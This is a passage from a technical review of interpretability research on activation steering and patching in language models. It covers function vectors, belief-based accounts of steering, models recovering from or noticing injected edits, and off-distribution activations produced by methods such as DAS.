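The scoring may partly explain the Qwen result. The wrong answer comes from the same task, so the margin measures whether the model picks the right word for the query, not whether it performs the right task. For "walk", the margin might compare "walked" with "sang". A vector that made the model rely more on the query and less on the misleading examples would favor "walked" without representing anything about the past tense.

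A further control adds the function vector only after the last layer. Its effect was close to zero (−0.032 in Qwen and 0.057 in Llama), which is evidence against the vector biasing the output directly. Shih and colleagues don't rely on this supplementary experiment, because another comparison in it narrowly missed a numerical tolerance.

Shih and colleagues used a late-subtraction test to check whether the model quickly turns the added vector into a task state that no longer needs it. They added a vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one, leaving in place everything the layers in between had computed. Across the two models and four tasks, 14 vectors had a clear effect before subtraction. Subtracting any of them removed its task-specific effect, unless the subtraction came at about layer 22 of 28 or later in Qwen, or about layer 18 of 32 or later in Llama. By those depths,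 unrelated vectors of the same size also affected the answer.

So the model doesn't seem to convert the vector early into something that persists without it. But a represented state could fail this test too, because it can stay in the residual stream until a later layer uses it. In the quaternion experiment, most of the edit's effect passed through an attention link about ten layers after the edit, so subtracting the edit before that link would presumably have undone that effect.

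Another possibility is that the vector acts as a general signal for "the correct answer". To test this, Shih and colleagues had the model answer with one of two arbitrary labels and varied which label was correct. Let g₀ be the change that steering makes in the preference for label 0 over label 1 when label 0 is correct, and g₁ the same change when label 1 is correct. Then

S = (g₀ − g₁) / 2

T = (g₀ + g₁) / 2

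S measures how far steering follows the correct answer, and T measures a fixed preference for one label. S was −0.315 in Qwen and −0.250 in Llama, but it would be positive if steering carried a correct-answer signal. T was −1.094 in Qwen and 0.225 in Llama. Without steering, Qwen chose the correct label in 93.3% of cases and Llama in 70.3%, so both models could usually follow the labels.

This rules out a general correct-answer signal and shows that part of the effect is a bias toward a particular label. It is weaker evidence against a task state, because a vector that set the task to "translate into Spanish" might not help a model choose between two labels and could even interfere with the choice.

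Shih and colleagues note that their main comparison covers only one task and one layer per model, both chosen because steering worked well there. The difference between Qwen and Llama could therefore come from the task, the layer or the steering strength instead of the model. Their transplant also changes only the last token, which doesn't rule out a task state spread over several positions.

Other papers disagree about where such a state would be. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) tried to transfer eight tasks, such as capitalizing a word or doubling a number, by replacing the activation at one layer and position. The transfer failed, and the paper attributes in-context learning to "output templates" distributed across the prompt. But *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) finds that useful function vectors form mainly at the colon just before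 each answer. Because their prompts also end with an answer prefix containing a colon, Shih and colleagues may have looked in the right position but too early in the network.

### Steering the quaternion model

Shih and colleagues also built a function vector for the quaternion task, where they already knew that a 16-dimensional register in the activation holds the sign. It produced the next sign that follows from the edited state in 64.3% of held-out examples, compared with 80% for the register edit. The function vector's edit was quite different, 2.19 times as large as the register edit and with only 5.7 to 13.4% of its squared length within the register.

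Shih and colleagues conclude that the function vector isn't simply a direct write to the register. Still, it may work partly by changing the register. The median cosine similarity between the two edits was 0.254. Multiplying this by 2.19 suggests that the function vector's component along the register edit is a little over half the size of that edit. Since changing one dimension is enough to change the sign in this task, that component might account for much of the function vector's effect. Removing it and repeating the test would show how much of the effect depends on it.

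### Steering as a change in prior belief

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, argue that steering changes what a model believes. They treat the model as weighing two hypotheses, for example that it should answer as a psychopathic character or that it should answer normally. In Bayesian terms, steering changes the model's prior odds between the hypotheses, and each example in the prompt provides evidence that updates those odds.

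On a logarithmic scale, these influences add up:

log odds = b + a·m + γN^(1−α)

Here b is the log odds before any steering or examples, m is the steering strength, and a is the effect of each unit of strength. N is the number of examples, γ sets how much they count, and α makes each further example count for less. The probability that the model answers in character is 1/(1 + e^(−log odds)).

Suppose b is −4, γ is 1 and α is 0.5. Without steering, the model needs 16 examples to reach even odds, because the square root of 16 is 4. If steering adds 2 to the log odds, the model needs only four examples. In general, the number needed is

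N* = [−(b + a·m)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

The equation predicts that the probability will follow an S-shaped curve both as N^(1−α) increases and as steering gets stronger. It also predicts that the two effects will add on the log-odds scale, so a small change in either can cause a large change in behavior near the crossover point.

Bigelow and colleagues tested these predictions on five personas, including narcissism and the belief that life has no meaning. They showed Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 answers given in character, then asked whether it would say various statements. They fitted the four constants for each persona. On steering strengths left out of the fit, the predicted and measured probabilities correlated at 0.98 on average. The predicted and measured crossover points correlated at 0.97. Two other small models and a 70-billion-parameter Llama gave similar results.

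The omitted strengths were often close to ones used in the fit, so this is mostly a test of interpolation. But fitting hundreds of averages this well with only four constants is still impressive. A simple bias toward "yes" or "no" also can't explain the results, because the in-character answer was "yes" for half the statements and "no" for the other half.

However, a good fit doesn't show that steering works through a belief. The log odds would follow the same equation if steering gave the in-character answer a constant boost just after the model had worked out which answer that was. The equation would also be the same whether steering changed the prior or added a fixed amount of evidence, since either adds a constant. Describing the change as a change in the prior is reasonable because its size doesn't depend on the prompt, but that description doesn't identify what happened inside the model.

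The experiments also leave out the most useful kind of evidence, which is how a steered model responds to examples that contradict the persona. Every example they use supports it. Evidence against the persona should lower the log odds by the same amount with or without steering. A stronger test would also have the model make decisions that depend on the persona, without asking whether it agrees with a statement. The equation is at least a useful description, and these tests would help show whether it describes a belief.

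The description also has limits. When steering became too strong, the answers moved toward 50%, regardless of the examples. Steering had no clear effect in some models, such as Phi-4-mini. Bigelow and colleagues also considered only pairs of alternatives, and *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) shows why more alternatives may need a different method. It steers models on questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. Moving an activation in a straight line gave outputs unlike the model's usual ones, while following the curve formed by natural activations gave more natural outputs. A single steering term, a·m, couldn't describe movement along such a curve.

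The Bayesian account can be compatible with Shih and colleagues' results, because it mainly predicts behavior. Their margin also measures log odds, and it changes roughly in proportion to the vector's length, as the equation would predict. Steering and examples could affect answers similarly while producing different activations. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) argues mathematically that steering almost always produces activations that no prompt could produce exactly, but it leaves open how close a prompt could get.

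### Whether related beliefs change together

A change of belief should also affect related beliefs. Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026), in *Stories in Space*, tested this by having Llama-3.1-8B read short stories and rate, after each sentence, how happy, sad, angry, surprising, frightening or disgusting the story was. Steering toward sadness also raised the ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness. Steering toward one emotion tended to raise the ratings for another more when the two were closer in the pattern of the model's unsteered ratings, with a correlation of 0.65.

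This result is harder to produce than a change in one rating, but it doesn't require the model to infer anything. The vectors for sadness and anger may overlap, in which case adding the sadness vector directly adds some of the anger vector. If anger ratings still rose after the overlap was removed from the sadness vector, later computation would have to link the two emotions.

Even then, a sad story isn't necessarily an angry one, so the edit doesn't imply an exact answer. A better test would add a sentence whose effect depends on what the model takes the story to be about. "She finally came home" might be comforting after a long absence but alarming after a threat. If steering changed how the model understood the story, adding the same sentence should affect the ratings differently depending on the steering.

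### Scoring patches on whole responses

Most of these tests look at a short answer, but many steering vectors target properties of a whole response, such as its style. Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, therefore scored patches on complete responses. In one example, the original prompt asks the model to explain time in prose, and a second prompt asks for the same explanation in verse. They save the response to each, then run the prose prompt with one attention head's output replaced by its output from the verse prompt. The patch's score is

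log p(verse response) − log p(prose response)

The log probability of a response is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, so a patch can get a high score through many small effects. If it makes each of 50 tokens 5% more likely, the whole response becomes more than 11 times as likely, even though a test of any one token would show very little.

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues used these scores to choose which heads to steer in three models. They tested three goals: making the model write in verse, refuse requests, or flatter the user less. Another model judged the results, and a response counted as a success only if it was also fluent and relevant. Averaged over a wide range of steering strengths and numbers of heads, steering succeeded 40% of the time with heads chosen by these scores, 34% with heads chosen by a probe, and 27% with random heads.

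The advantage was clearer for verse when the researchers added the usual difference between average activations, with success rates of about 36%, 15% and 14%. But when they replaced the heads' outputs with an average from the verse prompts, the probe's choices did better, at 30% compared with 16%. Whole-response scoring found useful heads, but which heads worked best also depended on the type of edit.

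A high score over many tokens doesn't imply a lasting internal state. To compute the probability of the verse response, the researchers feed its text to the model, and after the first line even an unpatched model is likely to continue in verse. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) distinguishes between scoring a patch at each next token and scoring its effect on the joint probability of a whole sequence. Using both scores would show whether the patch affects the entire response or mainly its first few words.

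Whole-response scores would be more informative about belief if the two responses followed from different states of the same world. For example, after someone swaps the contents of a red box and a blue box, one response could describe finding the key in the red box and the other finding it in the blue box. An edit that moved the key to the blue box before the swap should favor the response that finds it in the red box.

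## Edits that fade, are resisted or take hold in part

Many activation edits succeed only partly. Suppose a researcher edits a model's activations to make it treat the key as being in the blue box, although the story puts it in the red one. The edit could fall short in at least four ways.

| Outcome | Example |
|---|---|
| Only the direct answer changes | The model says the key is in the blue box, but also that the blue box is empty |
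| Old and new content mix | It says to open the blue box and take the key out of the red one |
| The model returns to the original | It says "blue", then corrects itself to "red" |
| The text breaks down | It writes "blue" over and over |

All four happen in practice. After Hase and colleagues edited a small transformer's weights, the model gave the new fact but almost never revised another fact that depended on it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) added concept vectors to the activations of Claude models and asked the models whether they noticed. In one response, a model given the vector for "ocean" denied noticing anything and then said that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed", so the edit had affected its wording but not its answer. In Othello-GPT, later layers restored the original color of an edited disc. When Macocco, Rodríguez and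 colleagues (2026) steered a small model toward the concept of a carrot in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, it repeatedly wrote "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot".

The same edit can have different outcomes at different strengths, so testing only one strength can be misleading. Lindsey found that models typically missed weak vectors, while strong ones could take over the response. A strong vector for "dust" made a model report a faint speck of dust, and still stronger vectors often produced garbled text. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) reports that steered text stayed fluent up to about 0.4 of the range of strengths tested, and that fluency collapsed beyond that point. The target concept also appeared most often at about 0.4.

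### Well-written text and consistent text

Studies of activation edits often report a "coherence" score, but the word covers both fluency (whether the text is well written) and whether its statements fit together. For an edit, the second property means edited-world consistency. "The key is in the blue box, and the blue box is empty" is fluent but inconsistent. If someone has just swapped the contents of the boxes, "key red box now" is the right answer for the edited world, though it is poor English.

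Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison of intervention success and text quality in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*. They edited four models to make them mention topics such as coffee, snow or chess in response to open-ended prompts, and counted an edit as successful if the topic appeared. Another language model judged the text's coherence, which combined grammar, consistency and relevance to the prompt. The edits often lowered coherence, and simply asking for the topic in the prompt worked better.

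That coherence score would be a poor test of belief. A judge who has read the original story would probably mark down an answer that puts the key in the blue box, even if the rest of the answer follows from that location. The judge would need to compare the answer with the edited story instead.

Macocco and colleagues made a similar comparison with newer methods, but gave separate scores for fluency, for whether the text contained the concept and for whether it followed the prompt. They tested four models of up to 14 billion parameters, each with and without training to follow instructions, on 60 concepts. In the versions without that training, steering that brought in the concept usually made the text less fluent and less relevant, partly because the models repeated themselves. The instruction-trained versions stayed fluent, but mainly because steering barely changed what they wrote.

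They also checked perplexity, which measures how hard a text is for another model to predict and is often used in place of fluency ratings. It did not correlate with fluency across their experiments, partly because endless repetition is easy to predict. The ratio of distinct words to total words did much better, with a correlation of 0.81. Neither measure would detect contradictions in a story written in varied, natural language.

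Combining scores can hide which outcome occurred. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) averages a concept score and a coherence score, each out of 100. A fluent answer with no trace of the concept and an incoherent answer full of it could both get 50. The human raters in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) judged fluency from the response alone, before they saw the instruction and the concept. That study left out concepts such as punctuation marks, because successful steering toward them looks the same as broken text.

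Separate scores still don't test consistency. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) uses a language model to rate text from "incomprehensible" to "excellent", and treats the rating as a sign of whether steering "merely biases token probabilities". But a model with a strong bias toward "blue" can write excellent prose. To detect the bias, researchers have to vary what happens next in the story, as with the shake and the swap. They should also count broken responses as failures. If an edit breaks the text in 40% of runs and produces the edited world's answer in the rest, its edited-world agreement is 60%, not 100%.

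### Recovery from off-topic steering

In the learned simulators, an edit's effect could fade after researchers stopped applying it. A model can also resume its original behavior while the edit is still being applied. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models from the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families 38 practical questions, such as how to organize a closet. They steered the models toward an unrelated topic at every token of the answer, using features from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to break activations into many features that are mostly inactive. For each feature, they set the steering strength so that a model's first attempt at an answer would score 30 out of 100 on average.

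Another model split each response into attempts, counting a new attempt only where the response explicitly started over, for example with "wait, that's not right". A response counted as a recovery if its last attempt scored higher than its first. Llama-3.3-70B started over in 7.4% of responses and recovered in 3.8%. The other four models, all smaller, recovered in less than 1%. Without steering, no model started over in any of 7,892 responses. Steering Llama-3.3-70B with vectors made from Wikipedia articles gave a similar recovery rate of 3.6%, so the effect doesn't depend on using an autoencoder.

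In one example, Llama was asked how to calculate probability while being steered toward body positions. It began with an answer about standing, sitting and lying down, wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and then explained probability. Its score rose from 0 to 75. But the corrected answer also mentioned Snell's law, an unrelated rule about how light bends, so the steering was still affecting the model after it returned to the question.

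The 3.8% rate includes only recoveries stated explicitly in the model's output. McKenzie and colleagues tried a judge that also looked for gradual returns to the topic, but its scores were too high. Responses it scored 8 or more out of 10 averaged 3.3 from a human rater. Silent recovery could therefore be rare or much more common than 3.8%. The instruction-trained models that Macocco and colleagues steered may have resisted silently, or the steering may have been too weak to affect them.

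### How much the text explains

A model might start over just because it has read its own off-topic text, without detecting anything unusual in its activations. To test this, McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered copy of Llama-3.3-70B the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered responses as the beginning of its own answer. The copy started over in 7.0 to 13.5% of cases, depending on the length of the text, and about 95% of these restarts improved the answer. On the same questions, the steered model started over in 2 to 3% of cases, and about half of its restarts did.

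Off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a restart, and steering seems to make restarts rarer and less successful. McKenzie and colleagues also found 26 features that contribute to restarts. Deleting them lowered the restart rate from 7.4% to 5.5%, while deleting random features did not lower it. But these features may respond only to off-topic text, so they aren't evidence that the model detects the steering itself.

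How the model stays on topic after restarting is harder to explain, since the steering is still pushing it off topic. One possibility is that a few on-topic sentences make further on-topic sentences more likely. McKenzie and colleagues tested this with 447 recoveries, using a simpler relevance score. For each recovery, they had an unsteered model write an on-topic passage as long as the text after the correction, then had the steered model continue it.

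| Text written under steering | Average score |
|---|---|
| With no passage supplied | 8.7 |
| Continuing from the supplied on-topic passage | 30.4 |
| The model's own text after its correction | 54.5 |

The supplied passage raised the score by about 22 points, while the model's own correction raised it by about 46, so on-topic text seems to explain roughly half of the improvement. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the rest may come from the wording of the correction or from internal mechanisms that resist the steering. A phrase such as "I made a mistake" could work like an instruction. When the researchers told the model in the prompt to get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic, it started over in 31.7% of responses, up from 7.4%.

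Selection may also explain part of the gap, because every recovered answer had by definition improved after the restart, while the continuations from the supplied passages could be good or bad. Researchers could reduce this problem by cutting off each recovered answer partway through and having the steered model finish it several times.

### Making a model accept a word as its own

Lindsey tested whether an edit can make a model accept a word it didn't choose as its own. Claude Opus 4.1 read a sentence and was asked for the word the sentence brought to mind. Lindsey filled in an unrelated word, such as "bread", as the model's answer, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Without an edit, the model normally said it was an accident.

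In the edited runs, Lindsey added the vector for "bread" to the activations at the sentence, before the filled-in answer. Across 50 sentence-word pairs, the model was less likely to call the word an accident when Lindsey added that word's vector than when he added no vector or another word's vector. Adding the vector later, at the question of whether the word was an accident, had no similar effect. The edit worked best slightly past the middle of the network. It was ineffective about two-thirds of the way through, where the same model was best at noticing added concepts. Lindsey also measured whether the model could still repeat the sentence, in case the edit had replaced what the model had read.

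Later computation seems to compare the word "bread" with the earlier activations, so the edit affects more than the word itself. A bias toward the word wouldn't explain the result, because the model only has to say whether it meant the word. Lindsey suggests that an attention head could check whether the earlier activations had predicted the word, so the model need not represent anything as rich as an intention.

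Sometimes the model's acceptance didn't last. In the "bread" example, the model claimed the word, gave an odd explanation for it, and then backed away from the claim. Lindsey didn't count such responses as apologies, so the score can include cases where the model first accepted the word and then rejected it.

In a related experiment with Llama-3.1-70B, G. and Lindsey (2026, *From Simulation to Enaction*) asked the model to think of a food and filled in "Haggis is" as the start of its answer. After it finished the answer, they asked it whether someone had written the beginning for it. Across five subjects, including foods and sports, its probability of saying yes ranged from 0.56 to 0.99. When they replaced the stored keys and values at the question with those from a prompt that asked for a description of haggis, the probability fell below 0.01 in four subjects and to 0.16 in the fifth, chemical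 elements.

The reverse edit also worked. When the model had chosen its own subject, replacing the keys and values with those for a different one made it wrongly report that the text had been filled in. This happened for all eight subjects tested, though the earliest of the several edit times tried worked for only five. In both directions, the edit could work even after the answer was complete, so the model must look back at the question when it makes the judgment.

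G. and Lindsey conclude that the model compares its answer with an intention stored at the question. But the replaced keys and values also encode the question itself. If the edit makes the model represent the question as one about haggis, the model could accept "Haggis is" as the start of an answer because it fits the question, without checking a stored intention. Asking the model to repeat the question after the edit would help distinguish these explanations.

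### Two explanations for a return to the original

A model that answers "blue" and then goes back to "red" may never have believed that the key was in the blue box. The edit may have biased the first answer without changing the belief, which then guided the next answer. Or the model may have held the new belief for a while and then dropped it because the story still places the key in the red box. In that case, going back to "red" is a sign of coherence, and a model that kept answering "blue" regardless of the evidence would seem less likely to have beliefs.

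Off-topic steering doesn't help much in deciding between these explanations. A vector for body positions doesn't encode a claim about how to calculate probability, so the model has no new belief to reject. Its recovery shows only that it still had access to the question.

The experiment by Dai and Fan is more relevant because their model went back to the list of swaps and undid the transplant when it could reason before answering. This looks like a rejection based on evidence, but the transplant may have changed some immediate answers without changing what the model took the locations to be.

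A model might also discard an edit because the activation is unusual, regardless of what it represents. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) report that large open models can detect that something is wrong after an edit but do not reliably identify the added concept, and tend to guess common, concrete words such as "apple". A model that works this way could reject a value without comparing it with any evidence.

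An edit may still be present inside a model that has returned to its original answer. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) added concepts to the earlier context of a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. By default, the model denied that concepts had been added, yet its activations contained clear signs of the edit, which weakened in the final layers. After the model read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its sensitivity to the edits rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

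Researchers could separate the explanations by keeping the edit the same and varying the evidence against it. The story could state that the key is in the red box, have a character guess that it is there, or say only that it is in one of the two boxes. They would then swap the contents of the boxes and ask where the key is now. If the edit made the model take the key to be in the blue box, the model should now answer "red", but a bias toward "blue" would still make it answer "blue".

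If the edit only biases the answer, the model should fail the swap question in all three versions. If the model adopts the new value but rejects it when the evidence is against it, it should pass when the story doesn't say which box holds the key, and fail more often as the evidence for the red box gets stronger. Success in the third version alone would show only that the edit can supply a belief where the model has none, so the version with the guess is important for testing whether the model adopts the edited value despite weak evidence against it. Changing one sentence in the story should also do less damage than blocking the model's access to the contrary text, as Christensen and colleagues did.

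Two comparisons would help test the remaining explanations. An equally large edit to something irrelevant, such as the color of the table, would show whether the model starts over whenever an activation is unusual. Researchers could also give an unedited model a story in which one sentence puts the key in the blue box and another puts it in the red one. If the edited model returns to "red" about as often as the unedited model chooses it, and the strength of the evidence affects both in the same way, the edited model is probably just handling conflicting information as it normally would.

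## Correct behavior produced by an unnatural route

An edited model could give all the right answers without working them out in its usual way. Suppose an edit makes a model treat the key as being in the blue box, and the model then handles every shake and swap correctly. The edit may have changed the representation that the model normally uses to keep track of the key. Or it may have activated another part of the network that is inactive during ordinary stories but happens to produce the same answers. In that case, the experiment would show that researchers can make the network produce those answers, but not how it normally keeps track of the key.

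This is a serious worry because many edits produce off-distribution activations, which are unlike any the model computes on natural inputs. Training does not ensure that later layers process these sensibly. The function vectors that were up to 77 times as long as the natural change are an extreme case, but even an edit made entirely of natural pieces can produce off-distribution activations.

### Swapping part of an activation

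An interchange intervention uses activation patching to test a hypothesis about where a model stores a variable, such as the key's location. The researcher takes only the part of the activation that supposedly holds the location in a source story (key in the blue box) and uses it to replace the same part in a base story (key in the red box). If the hypothesis is right, the model should continue the base story as if the key were in the blue box.

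The hard part is knowing which part of the activation to replace. Distributed alignment search, or DAS, learns this from examples. In the simplest case it looks for a single direction v of length 1, and the edit is

h ← h_base + [v · (h_source − h_base)] v

This copies the source activation's component along v and leaves the rest of the base activation alone. The search for v has four steps:

1. Collect pairs of base and source inputs, and work out what the model should answer if the variable took its value from the source.
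2. Start with a random v, make the swap, and measure the probability of that answer.
3. Adjust v to make the answer more likely, without changing the model's weights, and repeat.
4. Test the final v on new pairs. The share of correct answers is the interchange intervention accuracy.

The training rewards v only for producing the right answer, so any direction that produces it meets the objective, even one the model doesn't use on ordinary inputs.

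Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, give a two-dimensional example of how a swap can produce an unnatural activation. Suppose every natural activation for some class of inputs lies inside a circle of radius r. Measured from the center, one activation is at (r, 0) and another is at (0, r), both on the edge. Taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (r, r), whose distance from the center is

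√(r² + r²) = r√2 ≈ 1.41r

Each coordinate is natural, but the combination lies well outside the circle. Grant and colleagues prove that enough swaps of this kind will always produce such points, unless the natural activations fill a box whose sides line up with the coordinates. They also found that edited activations differed from natural ones in practice for a version of DAS, for patching with average differences, and for activations rebuilt by a sparse autoencoder.

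### When an unnatural activation matters

An unnatural activation can be harmless. If the next step multiplies the activation h by a matrix W, and the edit adds a vector v for which Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh, so the edit doesn't change the result. An edit can also be harmless when later layers use only the sign of some value and the edit changes only its size.

Grant and colleagues call a divergence "pernicious" if it activates a hidden pathway, a computation that is inactive on natural inputs but affects behavior once an edit turns it on. They show this in a small network that assigns an input to class A if any of three hidden units is active. Natural class A inputs activate the first or second unit, and class B inputs activate none. The third unit computes

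max(0, x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄)

which is zero for every natural input. Adding the average difference between the classes to a class B activation of (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The third unit's value is now 0.5, the other two remain at zero, and the network answers "A". The same edit to the other class B activation also gives "A", but through the first unit, which natural class A inputs do use. So one edit can succeed by a natural route on one input and by a hidden pathway on another, and the answers look equally good.

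A researcher who only wants to control the output may not care which unit produced it, but one who claims to have found how the network recognizes class A should care a great deal.

### A dormant pathway in GPT-2

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that searches like DAS can create a pathway instead of finding one. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input. From an input x it computes three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and its output is

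y = 2h₂ + h₃

The third value carries the input to the output. The first value also equals the input, but it is disconnected because the output does not depend on it. The second is dormant because it is always zero but would change the output if it weren't.

Suppose a researcher patches from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1, along the direction that mixes the first two values equally. The first value differs by 4 between the runs, so the patch adds 2 to each of the first two values. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Patching the third value would have given the same output. But this patch takes its information from the first value, which the output ignores, and passes it to the second, which the network never otherwise uses.

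Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 Small. One prompt names Mary and John, then describes John handing someone a bottle of milk, and stops just before the recipient's name. The correct next word is "Mary", the name that appears only once. Earlier work had found that the model tracks which name comes first, and that the MLP in a middle layer contributes little to this. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction for name order inside that MLP and another in the residual stream just after it. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. At 100% the average preference is gone, and above 100% the model favors the wrong name on average.

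| What they patched | Inside the MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The residual stream direction passes both checks. The MLP direction loses most of its effect without its disconnected part, and patching the whole MLP activation slightly strengthens the right answer. The MLP computes 3,072 hidden numbers but outputs only 768, so at least 2,304 hidden dimensions are disconnected, meaning they can't affect the output.

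Makelov and colleagues found that ROME's fact edits to the weights of GPT-2 XL closely resemble edits along a direction of this kind, and that removing the disconnected part eliminated almost all of the effect. A successful fact edit therefore doesn't show that the edited layer stored the fact, because the edit may have made the layer do something it didn't do before.

### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling these results illusions. They point out that the test also rejects the correct direction in the copying network. Removing the disconnected part of the direction for the third value leaves only 20% of its effect, so the output is 1.8 instead of 5. In their view, natural activations usually vary in directions that later layers ignore, and a good representation can include some of that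 variation.

The objection to the test is sound, because the test fails to pick out the correct direction in the copying network. By the same calculation, the misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect, so the test would select it over the correct one. If the researcher rescales what is left to length 1 before patching, both directions keep their full effect, and the test can't distinguish them.

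Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from real models. The MLP direction changed GPT-2's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they consider a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues also tested stored facts, but they trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts. A direction found this way may only return the second fact's answer.

The GPT-2 result doesn't depend only on the disputed test, though. Patching along the learned direction weakened the model's preference by almost half, while patching the whole MLP activation didn't weaken it at all, so the unedited layer doesn't seem to produce the effect. Makelov and colleagues think it unlikely that the MLP contains two signals about name order that normally cancel, and that the patch along the learned direction changes only one of them. One reason is that they could still find an effective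 direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, which wouldn't be expected to contain a learned signal about names.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain more generally how a part of an activation can have a larger effect than the whole. Let Δ be the difference between the source and base activations, and let w be the gradient, which describes how the output responds to small changes in the activation. To a first approximation,

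effect of patching along d = (d · w)(d · Δ)

effect of patching everything = w · Δ

If Δ = (1, 0) and w = (0, 1), the inputs differ only in a direction that doesn't affect the output, so patching the whole activation has no effect. But patching only along the diagonal between Δ and w has an effect of ½, which is the dormant pathway in two dimensions. If w = (1, 1) instead, patching the whole activation has an effect of 1. Patching only the direction with the largest effect gives 1.207, and patching only the direction at right angles to it gives −0.207, which add up to 1.

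The usual DAS objective rewards larger effects, so DAS tends to find directions that change the output more than replacing the whole input does. In one movie-review task, a DAS direction in the last activation before the output moved Qwen2.5-0.5B's answer three times as far as replacing the entire review. Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the objective, training the direction to match the effect of replacing the whole input. Researchers can therefore check whether a learned edit is too strong by comparing it with a patch of the whole activation at the same place. By this standard, even the good residual stream direction in GPT-2 is a little too strong, with an effect of 140.7% compared with 123.6% for the whole-activation patch.

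### Complete and selective edits

Another way to check an edit is to look at the edited activation itself. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) ask whether an edit is complete (it fully changes the property it targets) and selective (it leaves other properties alone). They tested BERT, an early language model that fills gaps in text, on sentences such as "the boy with the keys [gap] the door". The edit should make the model's activations represent the subject, "boy", as plural instead of singular, without changing how they represent "keys".

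To measure this, they trained separate probes on data not used to build the edits. If the edit's target is "plural", completeness is the probability that a probe for the subject gives to "plural". Selectivity measures how little the edit changes another probe's reading of the nearby noun. Both range from 0 to 1. The table gives results for three methods in the last layer, each at the strength that gave the best balance between the two.

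| Method | Completeness | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| AlterRep, which moves the activation across a linear probe's boundary | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| FGSM, which follows the gradient of a nonlinear probe | 0.89 | 0.40 |
| INLP, which removes what linear probes can read | 0.33 | 0.78 |

Stronger edits were usually more complete but less selective. No method did well in every layer. Of the methods tested, AlterRep did best in the last three layers, while FGSM and similar methods did better in earlier ones.

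These scores can reveal an edit that damages unrelated information, but a high score isn't evidence of a natural route. In *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026) built an edit that raises the score of one word, such as "are", and lowers that of another, such as "is". In the last layer, it adds a multiple of the difference between the two words' output vectors. This edit is an output bias by construction, yet it achieved perfect or nearly perfect completeness. A probe close to the output may be detecting the word the model is about to produce, so it can't show whether the edit changed the subject or only the verb.

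### Planting false routes on purpose

In a real network, nobody knows in advance which successful edits take a natural route. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solved this by adding false routes themselves. They tested GPT-2 Small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B on two tasks. In the agreement task, the model chooses between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet". In the gender task, it chooses between "he" and "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that".

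Each planted unit computes

a = max(0, u · x − b)

where x is the input to a later MLP layer and u is a chosen direction. Liu and Chen set the threshold b slightly above the largest value of u · x on any test prompt. The unit is therefore silent on all of those prompts, and the model answers them as before, but an edit that pushes the activation far enough along u turns the unit on. If an edit succeeds with the planted units working and fails when Liu and Chen switch them off, it succeeded by the wrong route. They ran 1,405,500 interventions in total.

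They planted four kinds of pathway. The first adds new units that affect the answer directly. The second sends extra input to one existing neuron, and the third spreads it over 64 neurons. In all three, at least some neurons reach values they never have on natural prompts. The fourth spreads the extra input over 128 neurons and keeps each one within its natural range, so only the combination is unusual.

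The obvious way to detect a wrong route is to measure how far the edited activation is from natural ones. Liu and Chen measured its distance to the nearest natural activation and its distance to a flat surface fitted to the 30 nearest, and they call the second measure local PCA. They scored each measure by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong-route success has a greater distance than a randomly chosen genuine success. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect measure gives 1, and a score below 0.5 means the measure tends to rank the two in the wrong order.

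Neither distance reliably distinguished wrong-route successes from genuine ones. Their AUROC never exceeded 0.62, and on the gender task it ranged from 0.21 to 0.46, so wrong-route successes there were usually closer to natural activations than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small edit change the decision, while a genuine success often needs a larger edit. A smaller edit is therefore not necessarily safer.

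Their own test looks at what happens after the edit. For each neuron in the later MLP layers, they record its range on natural prompts that lead to the same answer. They then rerun the edited model while clamping every neuron to its range, and measure how much of the model's preference for its answer disappears:

score = (preference lost through clamping) / (typical preference on natural prompts)

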